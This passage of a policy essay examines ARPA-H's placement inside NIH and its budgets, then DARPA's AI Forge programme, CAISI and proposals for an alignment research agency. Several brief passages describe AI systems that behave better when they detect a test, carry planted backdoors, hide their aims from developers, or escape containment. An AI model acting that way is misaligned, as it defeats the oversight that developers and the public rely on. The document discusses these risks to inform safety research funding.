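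The director also has no protection from dismissal. Someone who used the freedom to criticise the administration could lose the job the same afternoon.

### ARPA-H inside NIH

ARPA-H issued its first funding calls in March 2023, a year after Congress provided the money and six months after President Biden appointed Renee Wegrzyn as director. This timing fits Wegrzyn's view that NIH's computing support and security checks had helped. It does not prove Sudip Parikh right about the delays ARPA-H would have faced outside NIH, because a funding call only invites applications and contracts come later.

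Those services could have given NIH some control over ARPA-H. GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2024), a review of ARPA-H's hiring, found that more than two years after ARPA-H began work, it still depended on NIH's human resources office. NIH sent ARPA-H lists of applicants for ordinary civil service posts. For scientific posts that needed specialised skills, ARPA-H made no offer until NIH had cleared the candidate and checked their credentials.

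However, ARPA-H recruited most of its scientists under a special power that let it find and screen candidates itself. By July 2024 it had 118 employees, including 66 scientific staff, 46 of whom it had recruited this way. Its officials told GAO that they had trouble matching private salaries and finding diverse candidates with the right skills. They did not complain of obstruction by NIH, and said that reporting to the Secretary gave them some independence from it. They had a reason not to criticize NIH, because ARPA-H needs its help, but GAO's figures also suggest that NIH was not choosing ARPA-H's scientists.

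The clearest delay was in getting HHS to approve a reorganisation. ARPA-H began with 14 offices, and the act allowed no more than eight programme offices, plus any special project offices the director created. In September 2024, 21 months after the act passed, officials told GAO that they were still waiting for HHS's approval. They had put off writing a workforce plan until they got it. The department published the new structure in the Federal Register (2024) on 31 December. Putting the director under the Secretary had removed one layer of approval, but ARPA-H still needed the department's approval to reorganise.

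NIH does not seem to have used the advisory committee to influence ARPA-H's research either. The committee had not finished its charter by February 2024, when another GAO review recommended that it do so, so it was unlikely to be directing anything. Staff from ARPA-H, NIH and other health agencies were already meeting regularly to look for duplicate work.

It is less clear whether the administration initially followed the rule on separate budgets. In its first request after the act passed, for fiscal 2024, it asked for $2.5 billion for ARPA-H but included the money in NIH's total. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Congress had intended this. The rule requires a separate appropriation, not a separate document, so the administration could arguably comply by proposing a separate account and then adding it to NIH's total.

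The presentation could still affect how Congress saw the money. A member comparing NIH's budget with the previous year's might treat another $1 billion for ARPA-H as an increase for NIH, or as money taken from its cancer and heart institutes. But from fiscal 2023, Congress appropriated ARPA-H's money to an account under the Office of the Secretary, so NIH's director could not simply move it to other research.

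### The first director's dismissal

The Trump administration fired Wegrzyn on 14 February 2025, the day after the Senate confirmed Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary. Wegrzyn had served about two years and five months of a four-year term. An HHS spokesperson did not criticise Wegrzyn's work, but said that agencies' leaders often change "to align with the incoming president's priorities" (McKenzie, 2025, *ARPA-H Director Fired by Trump Administration*).

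The legal authority to dismiss Wegrzyn belonged to the President. Section 499A lets the President appoint the director and does not mention removal, and American courts generally assume that a power to appoint includes a power to dismiss unless Congress provides otherwise. HHS announced the decision but did not say who made it. The department also had a role in employing Wegrzyn, since GAO found that ARPA-H's director was on the payroll as a "special consultant", a category that HHS may use only for scientific posts.

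Congress could have let the President dismiss the director only for neglect or misconduct, but the courts might have struck this down. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the single director of a consumer finance regulator. A court might have treated ARPA-H's director differently, because the agency funds research and does not regulate anyone. A legally safer rule would have required the President to give Congress notice and reasons before dismissing the director. This would have made dismissal politically harder, though a determined President could still have replaced the director.

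The Senate had no say in the replacement either, because the post does not require its confirmation. This lets a president fill a vacancy quickly, but ARPA-H spent months under an acting director, Jason Roos. President Trump then appointed Alicia Jackson, according to *New Leadership of ARPA-H and ONR* (2025), a newsletter item from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies.

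The administration replaced Wegrzyn, a former programme manager in DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, with Jackson, a former deputy director of the same office. It seems to have wanted to choose its own director rather than create a different type of research agency.

The dismissal still weakens the protections that depend on the director. The act lets the director approve programmes, hire scientists and speak to Congress without asking NIH. But every director now knows that the fixed term does not protect them from being fired. A director who expects to be fired for defending an unpopular programme may cancel it without being told to.

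### Cancelled programmes, contracts and jobs

An ARPA is supposed to end projects, so cancellations alone do not show political interference. Section 499A requires programme managers to review each project within 18 months of funding it, and allows the director to end any project or programme that is not achieving its goals. Ordinarily, a project ends because the team misses a milestone and the manager recommends stopping. A termination is political if the work ends because its subject no longer suits the government, whatever its results.

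The most doubtful cases date from August 2025, when ARPA-H had an acting director. BioSpace's *Former DARPA Official Jackson Named ARPA-H Head* describes cuts to several programmes, including efforts to prevent cyberattacks on hospitals and use AI in medical imaging. The cuts came to about $150 million, a figure Politico obtained from eight anonymous sources. *ARPA-H Emerges as Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding and Staffing Fluctuations*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, counts three programmes terminated in 2025, the third on preventive care.

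HHS responded that ARPA-H was always checking that its work was "aligned with Administration priorities" and suited its role among other research funders. The second check resembles ordinary ARPA decision-making, because the act requires the director to avoid unnecessary duplication, but the first does not. HHS did not mention missed milestones.

But the administration still supported work on the same subjects as the cancelled programmes. ARPA-H's *News archive* records that the agency launched UPGRADE, a programme to protect medical devices from cyberattacks, in November 2025. The agency's budget request for 2027 includes other work on hospital security, preventive care and medical AI. It may have thought the cancelled programmes were poor, or it may have been saving money in case Congress accepted a much smaller budget. The August cuts probably reflected priorities rather than technical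 failure, but the evidence does not show that political appointees chose which programmes to cut.

Congress anticipated this problem in the act, which requires ARPA-H to report each year, as part of its budget request, which projects it ended in the previous fiscal year and why. August 2025 was in fiscal 2025, so Congress should have received the reasons with the request for fiscal 2027. In its published justification for that request, ARPA-H describes five examples of progress and promises to end failing projects quickly, but lists no terminated projects. The agency may have given Congress the list separately, but without it outsiders cannot tell whether a project was ended because it failed or because it was unwelcome.

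The next dispute was about VentureWell, a non-profit that ARPA-H had hired to run a hub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that helped research teams with business and regulatory problems. According to GBH's *Feds plan to close ARPA-H hub in Cambridge* (2026), an ARPA-H agreements officer notified VentureWell on 30 January 2026 that the government intended to end the agreement "in large part or in full". Work on a women's health programme was to continue.

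Most of the state's members of Congress protested to the President and Kennedy. The office of one of them, Lori Trahan, estimated that the order would directly affect 59 people at the hub. An ARPA-H official replied that the agency was evaluating its contractors and had no plans to close the hub. Skinner, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, reported that the agency announced on 20 February that it was ending its contracts with the managers of the Massachusetts hub and a similar one in Texas. It planned to keep offices in Boston and Dallas and deal more directly with the hubs' members.

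This looks more like a change of management than a political termination. ARPA-H dropped the contractors in both states, so the decision seems unlikely to have been aimed at Massachusetts. The law requires ARPA-H to work in at least three geographic areas, which may have helped to save the offices, but it does not protect the organisations that run them.

ArentFox Schiff also reports that ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees, more than a tenth of its staff, in the first week of February 2026. That same week, the President signed a law giving the agency another $1.5 billion. The firm presents the layoffs as part of an internal restructuring. A shortage of money in 2026 cannot have been the reason, though managers may have been preparing for a smaller budget in 2027. The director's freedom from civil service rules makes it easier to dismiss scientists as well as to hire them.

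ARPA-H has also lost staff over disputes elsewhere in the department. Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H data chief departs over disagreement with mRNA vaccine rollback* reports that the data chief, Thomson, called the government's retreat from mRNA vaccines "the single most stupid thing they could be doing". His departure shows that an agency inside a department can lose staff over departmental policies it does not control, but is not evidence of interference in an ARPA-H programme.

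### A new agenda and old programmes

Kennedy and President Trump call their health policy "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA), and it gives special attention to chronic disease. In an April 2026 interview for *ARPA-H Refocuses To Embrace MAHA Priorities* (Robles, 2026), Jackson said that ARPA-H had shifted its focus to projects that fit this agenda, including work on longevity and on rare and neurodegenerative diseases.

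The agency's budget request for fiscal 2027 organises its research under five headings:

- chronic disease
- American manufacturing and rural access
- proactive approaches to well-being
- the security, efficiency and transparency of healthcare
- American leadership in frontier health technologies

Under Wegrzyn the agency had four, which were health science futures, scalable solutions, proactive health and resilient systems.

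The new headings make the change look bigger than it is, because they are broad enough to include most of the old work. PROSPR, which looks for early signs of ageing so that researchers can test treatments faster, began in December 2024 under President Biden and now comes under the third heading. ADVOCATE, which uses AI to help manage heart disease, appears under both chronic disease and American manufacturing. BIOGAMI, which designs proteins to treat neurodegenerative diseases, appears under both chronic disease and frontier technologies. ARPA-H probably did not design these last two programmes to fit the headings, since it lists each of them twice.

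Although the administration has changed what ARPA-H emphasises, its research has not become noticeably more cautious either. The agency still wants to print a working human heart in under an hour. So far its researchers have printed a full-sized heart structure in four hours, which is a long way from a heart that beats. New plans include a radiotherapy that works against all cancers and the replacement of whole organ systems. These descriptions come from a document written to win money from Congress, but the projects are very different from the checkpoint equipment that came to fill HSARPA's portfolio.

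The agenda may matter more for new programmes. ARPA-H tells Congress that the 2027 money would support "new initiatives spurred by MAHA Commission findings and emergent Administration priorities". The MAHA Commission is a group of senior officials the President set up to study childhood disease. In the ARPA model, programme managers are supposed to find the problems. Section 499A requires a manager to confirm that each project fits the agency's goals, but those goals cover almost any ambitious medical technology. A manager could therefore satisfy the law with an idea from the commission, even if a better idea unrelated to MAHA never reached the director.

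An elected government has a good claim to influence how its departments spend public money, and DARPA too has worked on problems that the Secretary of Defense's office considered important. But these priorities can change before long-range research is finished. A new American presidential term begins every four years, so one will always begin during a programme that lasts longer than that. A three-year programme that starts at a random point in the cycle has a three in four chance of the same thing happening. Many presidents win a second term or leave research alone, but a programme manager cannot know in advance whether either will happen.

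### Congress and the money

Congress has protected ARPA-H's budget better than section 499A has protected its director. The table gives the agency's funding history in billions of dollars. The administration intended its first funding request to cover three years.

| Fiscal year | Administration's request | House proposal | Senate proposal | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
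| 2023 | 5.0 | 2.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2026 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2027 | 0.945 | not in the request | not in the request | not in the request |

The House proposed cutting ARPA-H's budget before the Trump administration did. For both 2024 and 2025 it proposed $500 million, a third of the existing budget. Section 499A authorises the same amount for each year from 2024 to 2028, so members who wanted a smaller agency could cite the agency's own law. The Senate proposed $1.5 billion both times, and ARPA-H received that amount. For 2026 the House agreed with the administration's proposal of $945 million, but the Senate's figure prevailed again.

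The separate appropriation probably helped, because members could see exactly what ARPA-H would receive and restore it without changing the rest of NIH's budget. HSARPA's supporters could not easily have done the same, since the agency had no budget line of its own. But the rule did not stop the administration from requesting a large cut, and Jackson presented the $945 million to Congress as a budget that "supports the agency's mission".

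That cut would be $555 million, or 37 per cent. Wegrzyn estimated that most ARPA-H programmes would cost $50 million to $100 million each, so the lost money could pay for five to eleven of them. ARPA-H would also lose a much larger share of its budget than NIH. AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026), a summary by an association for blood and cell therapies, puts the proposed NIH cut at $5 billion, or about 11 per cent, which would leave NIH with $41 billion.

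Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026, two months into the fiscal year. AIP's science policy news service reported that spending decisions would wait until the session after the November elections, with a funding deadline of 11 December. If Congress passes another continuing resolution, ARPA-H will probably keep receiving money at about its 2026 rate. This would avoid the proposed cut for a time, but managers would not know whether they could afford new programmes.

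An appropriation also does not guarantee that the agency will use the money promptly. ARPA-H aims to commit 60 per cent of each year's funds to specific work in the first year. In fiscal 2025 it committed 6.9 per cent, or roughly $100 million out of $1.5 billion. The money does not expire at once, since Congress made ARPA-H's first two appropriations available for three fiscal years. But a parent that wants to slow an ARPA down could let money accumulate, then use the unspent balance to argue for a smaller budget.

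It is unclear whether this happened at ARPA-H. The agency changed directors during fiscal 2025 and was short of programme managers, with 27 against a target of 50, though that was up from the 15 GAO counted in July 2024. Its 2027 request does not give the percentage for earlier years, so the low figure might have been normal for a young agency still spending previous appropriations.

Staff numbers have hardly grown. In 2024 ARPA-H planned to have 205 people by the end of fiscal 2026, just under the legal limit of 210. In its latest budget request, the agency puts the 2026 figure at the equivalent of 132 full-time staff and asks for no increase in 2027. Congress kept the agency's funding flat, but ARPA-H has far fewer people to spend it than it expected.

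### Its legal home and the plan to move it

Budget documents from 2026 place ARPA-H in different parts of HHS. AABB's summary of the President's request lists the proposed cut to ARPA-H under NIH, while ARPA-H's *Operating Plan for FY 2026* has the heading "Office of the Secretary". HHS also treats the agency separately in some administrative matters. For example, HHS's *2026 Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health Contingency Staffing Plan* covers what the agency's staff would do if funding lapsed.

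Legally, ARPA-H is still part of NIH. Counsel Stack's *Advanced Research Projects Agency–Health* reproduces section 499A as amended through Public Law 119-99, which the current Congress passed. The section's opening sentence still establishes the agency "within the National Institutes of Health". The other label describes the agency's funding, which can go through the Secretary's office without changing where the agency legally belongs.

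In its 2025 plan to reorganise the department, the Trump administration proposed moving ARPA-H to a new Office of Healthy Futures under the Secretary, where it would have merged with BARDA, which develops emergency treatments and vaccines. The department's emergency preparedness administration, which includes BARDA, would have moved to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to *What the HHS Reorganization Means for BARDA*, a guide to the plan by the consultancy EverGlade.

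Kennedy cannot complete this move without Congress, because an administrative order cannot rewrite section 499A. ARPA-H's 2027 budget request contains no legislative proposals, so the administration did not use it to request this change. Kennedy could still achieve part of the merger informally by having the two agencies share offices or plan their research together, since ARPA-H's director already reports to him.

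On paper, the merger would give opponents of the NIH placement what they wanted in 2022, a health ARPA outside NIH. It might also help with transition, since BARDA has experience taking medical products through trials and regulation. A company with a promising vaccine from an ARPA-H programme could get its next funding from the same office.

But BARDA's work is more urgent than most of ARPA-H's. During an epidemic, a joint office would have good reasons to move people and money from organ printing to vaccines, and some might never return. HSARPA's mixed mission caused the same problem. A separate appropriation for ARPA-H would reduce the risk, but section 499A only requires its budget request to be separate from NIH's, not from BARDA's, and the bans on NIH campuses and recent NIH staff would not help.

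## Where government alignment research sits now

In June 2026 DARPA launched AI Forge, a programme to fund university research on understanding, controlling and securing advanced AI systems. DARPA runs it with two civilian bodies. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research at American universities, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, tests new AI models.

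The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, and named DARPA to lead it. ARPA programme managers usually choose their own subjects, but Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, started from research areas that the White House had named. DARPA and its partners then had to decide what to ask of researchers in each area.

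### Fifteen challenges

DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the programme's guide for university teams, sets out five challenges in each area.

| Area | What DARPA wants researchers to work on |
|---|---|
| AI interpretability | Finding the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions; tracing failures that appear only after long interactions; automating explanations; following an AI agent's plans, tool use and memory; judging scientific results produced by AI |
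| AI control | Models that recognise their own uncertainty and defer to people; records of where every component came from; secure containment of agents; correcting agents while they run; tests that predict performance in real use |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting corrupted training data; defending against attackers who adapt; keeping groups of agents working when an enemy has subverted some of them; securing systems that go on learning; measuring robustness credibly |

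The first two areas contain a good deal of alignment research, though DARPA does not call it that. The guide distinguishes two ways a system can end up with the wrong aim. In goal misspecification, the designers reward something other than what they want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a habit that works in training but fails in a new situation. Suppose engineers train a drone to fly home, and the landing pad in every training flight is next to a red roof. The drone may learn to head for red roofs, and the error will not show until it flies over a different town.

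DARPA wants models that can detect when a task is beyond their abilities and stop to ask for guidance. It wants ways to contain an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) even if the agent's learned goals differ from its operator's. It also wants tests that still work on agents that can recognise a test and behave better during it. A civilian alignment agency would probably fund all of this.

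Most of the third area is security research, because it concerns deliberate attacks, but some of it overlaps with alignment research. An attacker who slips a few files into a model's training data can create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only in particular circumstances. A method for finding backdoors might also find hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

Military needs have shaped some of the challenges. The challenge on systems that keep learning after deployment is based on the premise that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", because periodic retraining is often too slow in a conflict. The researchers' task is to make such learning secure. The premise takes for granted the answer to an important alignment question, which is whether anyone should deploy a system whose behaviour can change after its last safety test.

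### Who chooses the problems and the projects

The challenges came largely from a workshop in January 2026, where DARPA brought together eight companies that build the most advanced AI models, the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. The final list also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. DARPA does not mention any university researchers in its account of the workshop, although they will do the work.

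This resembles the way HSARPA's parent came to collect "capability gaps" from the border, transport and protective services. But the 15 AI Forge challenges are much broader. None belongs to a single agency or piece of equipment, whereas HSARPA ended up with managers for checked baggage and air cargo.

DARPA plans to update the list every six months, and a project can last twelve months. The list could therefore change twice during a project, and a proposal for further work would have to fit the challenges listed at the time. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that changes this quickly, but it gives less assurance to a researcher whose question may take five years to answer.

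Selection also differs from the usual ARPA arrangement, in which one manager and one director decide. GovSignals, which operates the programme's website, says in *About AI Forge* that Riverside Research collects short proposals and passes them to a governing council. The council invites some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and each team demonstrates its results to the council at the end.

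The slides for *Frontier AI for National Security*, a talk by the programme's manager (Marge 2026), show DARPA as the lead and NSF as co-lead, with one advisory board for the AI companies and another for national security. It is hard to tell from outside how much influence each has. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including NSF and CAISI. The other 11 all work in defence or intelligence, and include IARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks.

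Each university may also submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration, which adds a layer of review before any proposal reaches the council. Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Berkeley, both on GovSignals' list of participants, have many AI researchers between them. If several groups at one university want to apply, someone there has to choose, and may well prefer the safest proposal or the best-known professor.

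### Money and publication

DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more, according to its *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities. GovSignals reports that the first round was capped at $1.5 million per project, with computing costs counted separately. None of these documents gives a total budget. Ten awards a year at that cap would cost $15 million, or about 0.3 per cent of DARPA's requested budget for fiscal 2027.

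For a university, access to the companies' models and computers could matter as much as the cash. Marge's slides mention "frontier model credits", but credits normally let a researcher query a model without inspecting its internal workings. That is enough for some of the challenges, such as tracing a failure from outside. A team that wants to know which internal mechanism caused a decision would need deeper access from the company, or would have to study a model that anyone can download.

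The companies' role also creates a possible conflict of interest. They helped define the challenges and may supply the models that university teams examine. Although a company has good reasons to want reliable models, it has less reason to help outsiders publish evidence that its models are unreliable.

The programme's publication terms are more open than one might expect from its sponsors. Projects must qualify as "fundamental research", which the US government uses to mean work whose results are ordinarily published and shared. Teams are expected to release what they produce under a permissive open-source licence, which lets others use and modify it. DARPA told universities unwilling to share their intellectual property not to respond to its request.

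In the same request, DARPA asked universities whether they could support classified research or handle restricted but unclassified information. It may only have been surveying their capabilities, but it would also need to know this if it later wanted to develop a promising result in restricted work.

DARPA is stricter about who may take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead a project. Other researchers can join in lesser roles, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. American AI laboratories rely heavily on graduate students from abroad, so this could exclude or delay some of the people best able to do the work.

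DARPA's *AI Forge* web page reports nearly 130 responses from universities. In August 2026 GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results, so the terms were still untested. The difficult case will be a project that finds a serious weakness in a model the armed forces already use.

### CAISI and the Commerce Department

CAISI is the most obvious civilian home for this work in the United States. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its main task is to assess new AI models, which companies share with it voluntarily, so it does more testing than long-range research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at only $10 million a year, less than seven AI Forge projects would cost at the first round's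 cap.

CAISI has not been very stable under its civilian parent. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). The office has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

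By November the office had also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear this could lead to findings being softened to suit the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and money.

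The anonymous account may be incomplete, but the civilian testing office's lack of recent publications is easier to verify. It is a reason not to assume that a civilian parent guarantees openness, especially as a military programme currently promises to publish openly.

Congress may give the office a firmer legal basis. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the office into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The office would still need a separate appropriation, and whether the law protected its publications or its reporting line would depend on the bill's details.

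### Britain and France

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press reports that CAISI's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, which would give the institute roughly $80 million a year. It tests advanced models and does its own research on their risks. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers, supported by companies, charities and other public bodies. The fund makes the institute a clearer example of public funding for alignment than CAISI, although much of the institute's other work concerns present-day models. The institute works with security ministries without belonging to one, and has a joint team with the Home Office, which is responsible for policing, on criminal misuse of AI.

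The same department sponsors the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's version of an ARPA. In 2024 ARIA began a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which set out to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system would behave safely. This is probably the closest existing match to an ARPA for alignment, but it is one programme in an agency that also funds work in areas such as climate and robotics, and the agency sits under a science ministry.

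France has gone further towards putting this work under a security body. The government announced its national institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, in early 2025. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister, steers it with a directorate of the economy ministry. INESIA has no separate legal identity. It links four existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency, which is part of the secretariat, and Inria, a civilian computer science institute. Its remit covers evaluation and research on AI security, but it does not give programme managers money to spend on risky outside projects.

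### Proposals for a new home

In 2023 Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety under the Energy Department or a civilian agency. The leading AI companies would share their plans with the government in confidence and contribute experts. Work on the most powerful systems would happen in government computing centres cut off from outside networks, so that a dangerous system could not escape onto the internet.

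The Energy Department is a natural candidate for a project like this. Its national laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and have guarded nuclear secrets for decades. The department also houses ARPA-E, so Congress has already passed a law protecting a research agency there. But a large central project with secure facilities is quite different from an ARPA, because it would concentrate people and money on a few approaches instead of spreading them over many small projects.

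The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, proposes enlarging CAISI and giving it access to secure defence and energy facilities. This would keep a civilian office in charge of relations with the companies. CAISI would still need classified knowledge for some tests. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, for example, testers need to know which of its answers are correct, and the people who can tell them work in secure laboratories.

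This kind of access depends on the host. HSARPA and ARPA-H both relied on other organisations for contracts or recruitment, and borrowing a laboratory could cause similar delays if its owner had more urgent work. An enlarged CAISI would also remain vulnerable to changes of leadership and reporting line like those of 2026, unless Congress addressed them in law.

Some advocates of security-focused AI work favour placing it in DHS or the Energy Department. DHS has a good claim to research on AI attacks against power grids, hospitals or airports, because protecting such systems is part of its job. Its claim to general alignment research is weaker, because an AI system that hides its aims from its developers is a problem long before anyone uses it in critical infrastructure. DHS also has little money for research of any kind.

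The Energy Department is harder to classify because it spends about half its budget maintaining the country's nuclear weapons but also funds a great deal of open science. An alignment agency in its science office would have a very different parent organization from one in its weapons administration.

No government appears to have created an alignment ARPA in a security ministry, and none of these proposals describes one in detail, so the case for or against a separate agency is still hypothetical. AI Forge comes closest because it funds alignment research from inside the Defense Department. But it is a programme within DARPA, with a manager instead of a director, and DARPA can end it like any other programme.

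## An alignment ARPA inside a security ministry

Suppose a government sets up an alignment ARPA in a security ministry with $200 million a year. Its budget would be small but plausible. The White House requested the same amount for ARPA-E for fiscal 2027, which would be a 43 per cent cut, according to AAU, an association of American research universities.

In its first year the agency receives two good proposals. One team wants to develop a theory of what evidence from inside a model would show which aims it has learned. Testers can watch what a model does, but a model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends. The work would take five years and cost $6 million a year, and nobody in the ministry has asked for it.

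The other team proposes a tool that would put a new model through thousands of simulated emergencies at a power station and list the cases in which the model did something dangerous. It would take one year to build and cost $10 million. The ministry's cyber defence service, one of its operating components, wants the tool because electricity companies keep asking whether they can trust AI agents with their control systems.

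The agency can easily afford both projects. But many later proposals will resemble one or the other, and where the agency sits in government will affect how it divides its money between the two kinds.

### Three placements

The government could put the agency under the ministry's research directorate, as HSARPA was. It could give the agency its own appropriation and have the director report to the minister, as ARPA-H's director reports to the health secretary. Or it could make the agency an office of an established defence research agency such as DARPA, where $200 million would be about 4 per cent of the budget.

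| Control | Under a research directorate | Reporting to the minister | Office of a defence research agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | The directorate, after hearing from the components | The agency's director | The office's managers, with the research agency's approval |
| Reporting line | The head of research | The minister | The research agency's director |
| Budget | A share of the directorate's money | Its own appropriation | A share of the research agency's money |
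| Staff and services | The ministry's | Its own hiring, the ministry's security checks | The research agency's existing recruiters and contract officers |
| Publication | The ministry's rules | The ministry's rules, unless the law says otherwise | The research agency's rules, often project by project |

Under a research directorate, the tool has a large advantage because the cyber defence service can describe the need for it and promise to use it. The head of research could still protect the theory by setting aside part of the budget, as Jay Cohen did for HSARPA. Setting aside a tenth of the agency's money, roughly the share of HSARPA's early work that resembled DARPA's, would protect $20 million a year, enough for three projects like the theory. The other $180 million would go to work that some part of the ministry had requested.

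A director who reports to the minister can approve both projects without consulting the cyber defence service. But the minister will have to answer for a blackout caused by an AI agent, and rarely for a theory nobody developed. The minister's office will therefore keep sending urgent requests, and the director will have to decide how many to refuse.

In a defence research agency, the theory's supporters have to convince an office director and the agency's director, who are both used to problems that take five years and that no user has raised. They also have to explain how the theory would help the armed forces. They could do this honestly, since an army needs to know what goals its AI agents are pursuing. But justifying the research this way would shift it towards the models that soldiers use and away from, say, models that mislead their developers during training.

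### Four annual reviews

The tool is finished in time for its first annual review, while the theory has to pass four reviews to reach its fifth and last year. If the theory has an 80 per cent chance of passing each review by a panel that includes the cyber defence service, its chance of passing all four is 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If the agency's own managers judge it only against its milestones, and it has a 95 per cent chance each time, its chance of passing all four is 81 per cent.

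| Chance of passing each review | Chance of passing all four | Average years of funding | Spending per completed project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 3.4 | $49 million |
| 90% | 66% | 4.1 | $37 million |
| 95% | 81% | 4.5 | $33 million |

The last column includes the money spent on similar projects that a panel stopped partway. Without cancellations, each completed project would cost $30 million. Even a panel that passes four out of five projects at each review ends most five-year projects before they finish, which raises the cost of each completed one by almost two-thirds.

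These odds are invented, and the calculation treats each review as independent of the others. If the same people sit on the panel every year, those who liked the theory once will probably like it again, so its chance of surviving will be higher than 41 per cent. Turnover among officials brings the odds back towards the figures in the table.

The agency should still stop funding a theory that has failed its milestones. The harm comes from ending projects for other reasons, such as the lack of a user inside the ministry. Outsiders would find it hard to tell when this has happened, because after two years a promising theory and a dead end may both have produced some partial results and a list of open problems.

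### A budget cut and a new minister

In the third year the government cuts the agency's budget by a quarter, or $50 million. If the agency belongs to a research directorate, the head of research decides where the cut falls. By then the cyber defence service is using the tool and has asked for a second version, so the theory work is easier to stop than the tool. HSARPA's parent similarly cancelled multi-year programmes early when its budget fell.

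If the agency has its own appropriation, it can ask legislators to restore a specific sum, as Congress did for ARPA-H in fiscal 2026. But a separate budget line is easy for a finance ministry to single out for cuts. Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) lists ARPA-H and NIST, CAISI's parent, among the civilian bodies facing proposed cuts of at least 37 per cent.

A defence research agency the size of DARPA could cover the whole $50 million by cutting its other work by about 1 per cent. It could also close the alignment office without attracting much attention. The US Army had three budget lines for AI and machine learning research in fiscal 2026, worth $68 million together. The request for 2027 has no money for any of them, according to *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the official table of military research spending from the Department of War (the Trump administration's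 name for the Defense Department). The Army may have moved the work under other headings, but the table does not show where.

A new minister arrives in the fourth year. In the first placement, the minister can appoint a new head of research, who can then reorganise the agency, as each of HSARPA's early under secretaries did. In the second, the minister can press for a new director or, if the law allows, dismiss the current one. In the third, the research agency's director sits between the minister and the alignment office, which helps if that director likes the theory. In all three, the programme manager who chose the theory may already have left.

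### The case for a security parent

Security ministries have more money. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed increasing defence spending by 44 per cent and cutting other spending by 10 per cent, BioPharma Dive reported. The Defense Department requested $344 billion for research, development and testing, and $200 million would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that. A defence minister could protect the theory for five years without taking a noticeable amount from anyone else, while a science minister with a shrinking budget would have to take the money from other researchers.

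Part of the defence increase is uncertain. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's request, included $350 billion in additional mandatory funding, which Congress would have to pass through a separate process. Without that money, the increase would be about 9 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its spending bill, says the bill moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into regular appropriations to make funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". Few civilian agencies receive help of this kind, although Congress raised the health department's budget the previous year after the White House tried to cut it.

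Some security bodies also face budget cuts. CISA, the Department of Homeland Security agency that defends civilian computer networks, has angered the president and his allies with its past work on election security. GovExec (2026) reports that the White House sought to cut about $490 million from CISA's $3 billion budget for fiscal 2026 and has proposed a cut more than $200 million larger for 2027. The budget argument is therefore much stronger for the Defense Department than for security ministries in general.

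A security parent can also provide protected computers. A team looking inside an advanced model needs its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from determined states without government help. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at every kind of mental work.)

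Building such protection from scratch would be expensive. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's plan to enlarge CAISI, estimates set-up costs of $155 million to $275 million and running costs of $67 million to $155 million a year. These figures cover the whole of the enlarged CAISI, including its staff, but they suggest that an agency with $200 million could not afford both a secure computing centre and a full research programme.

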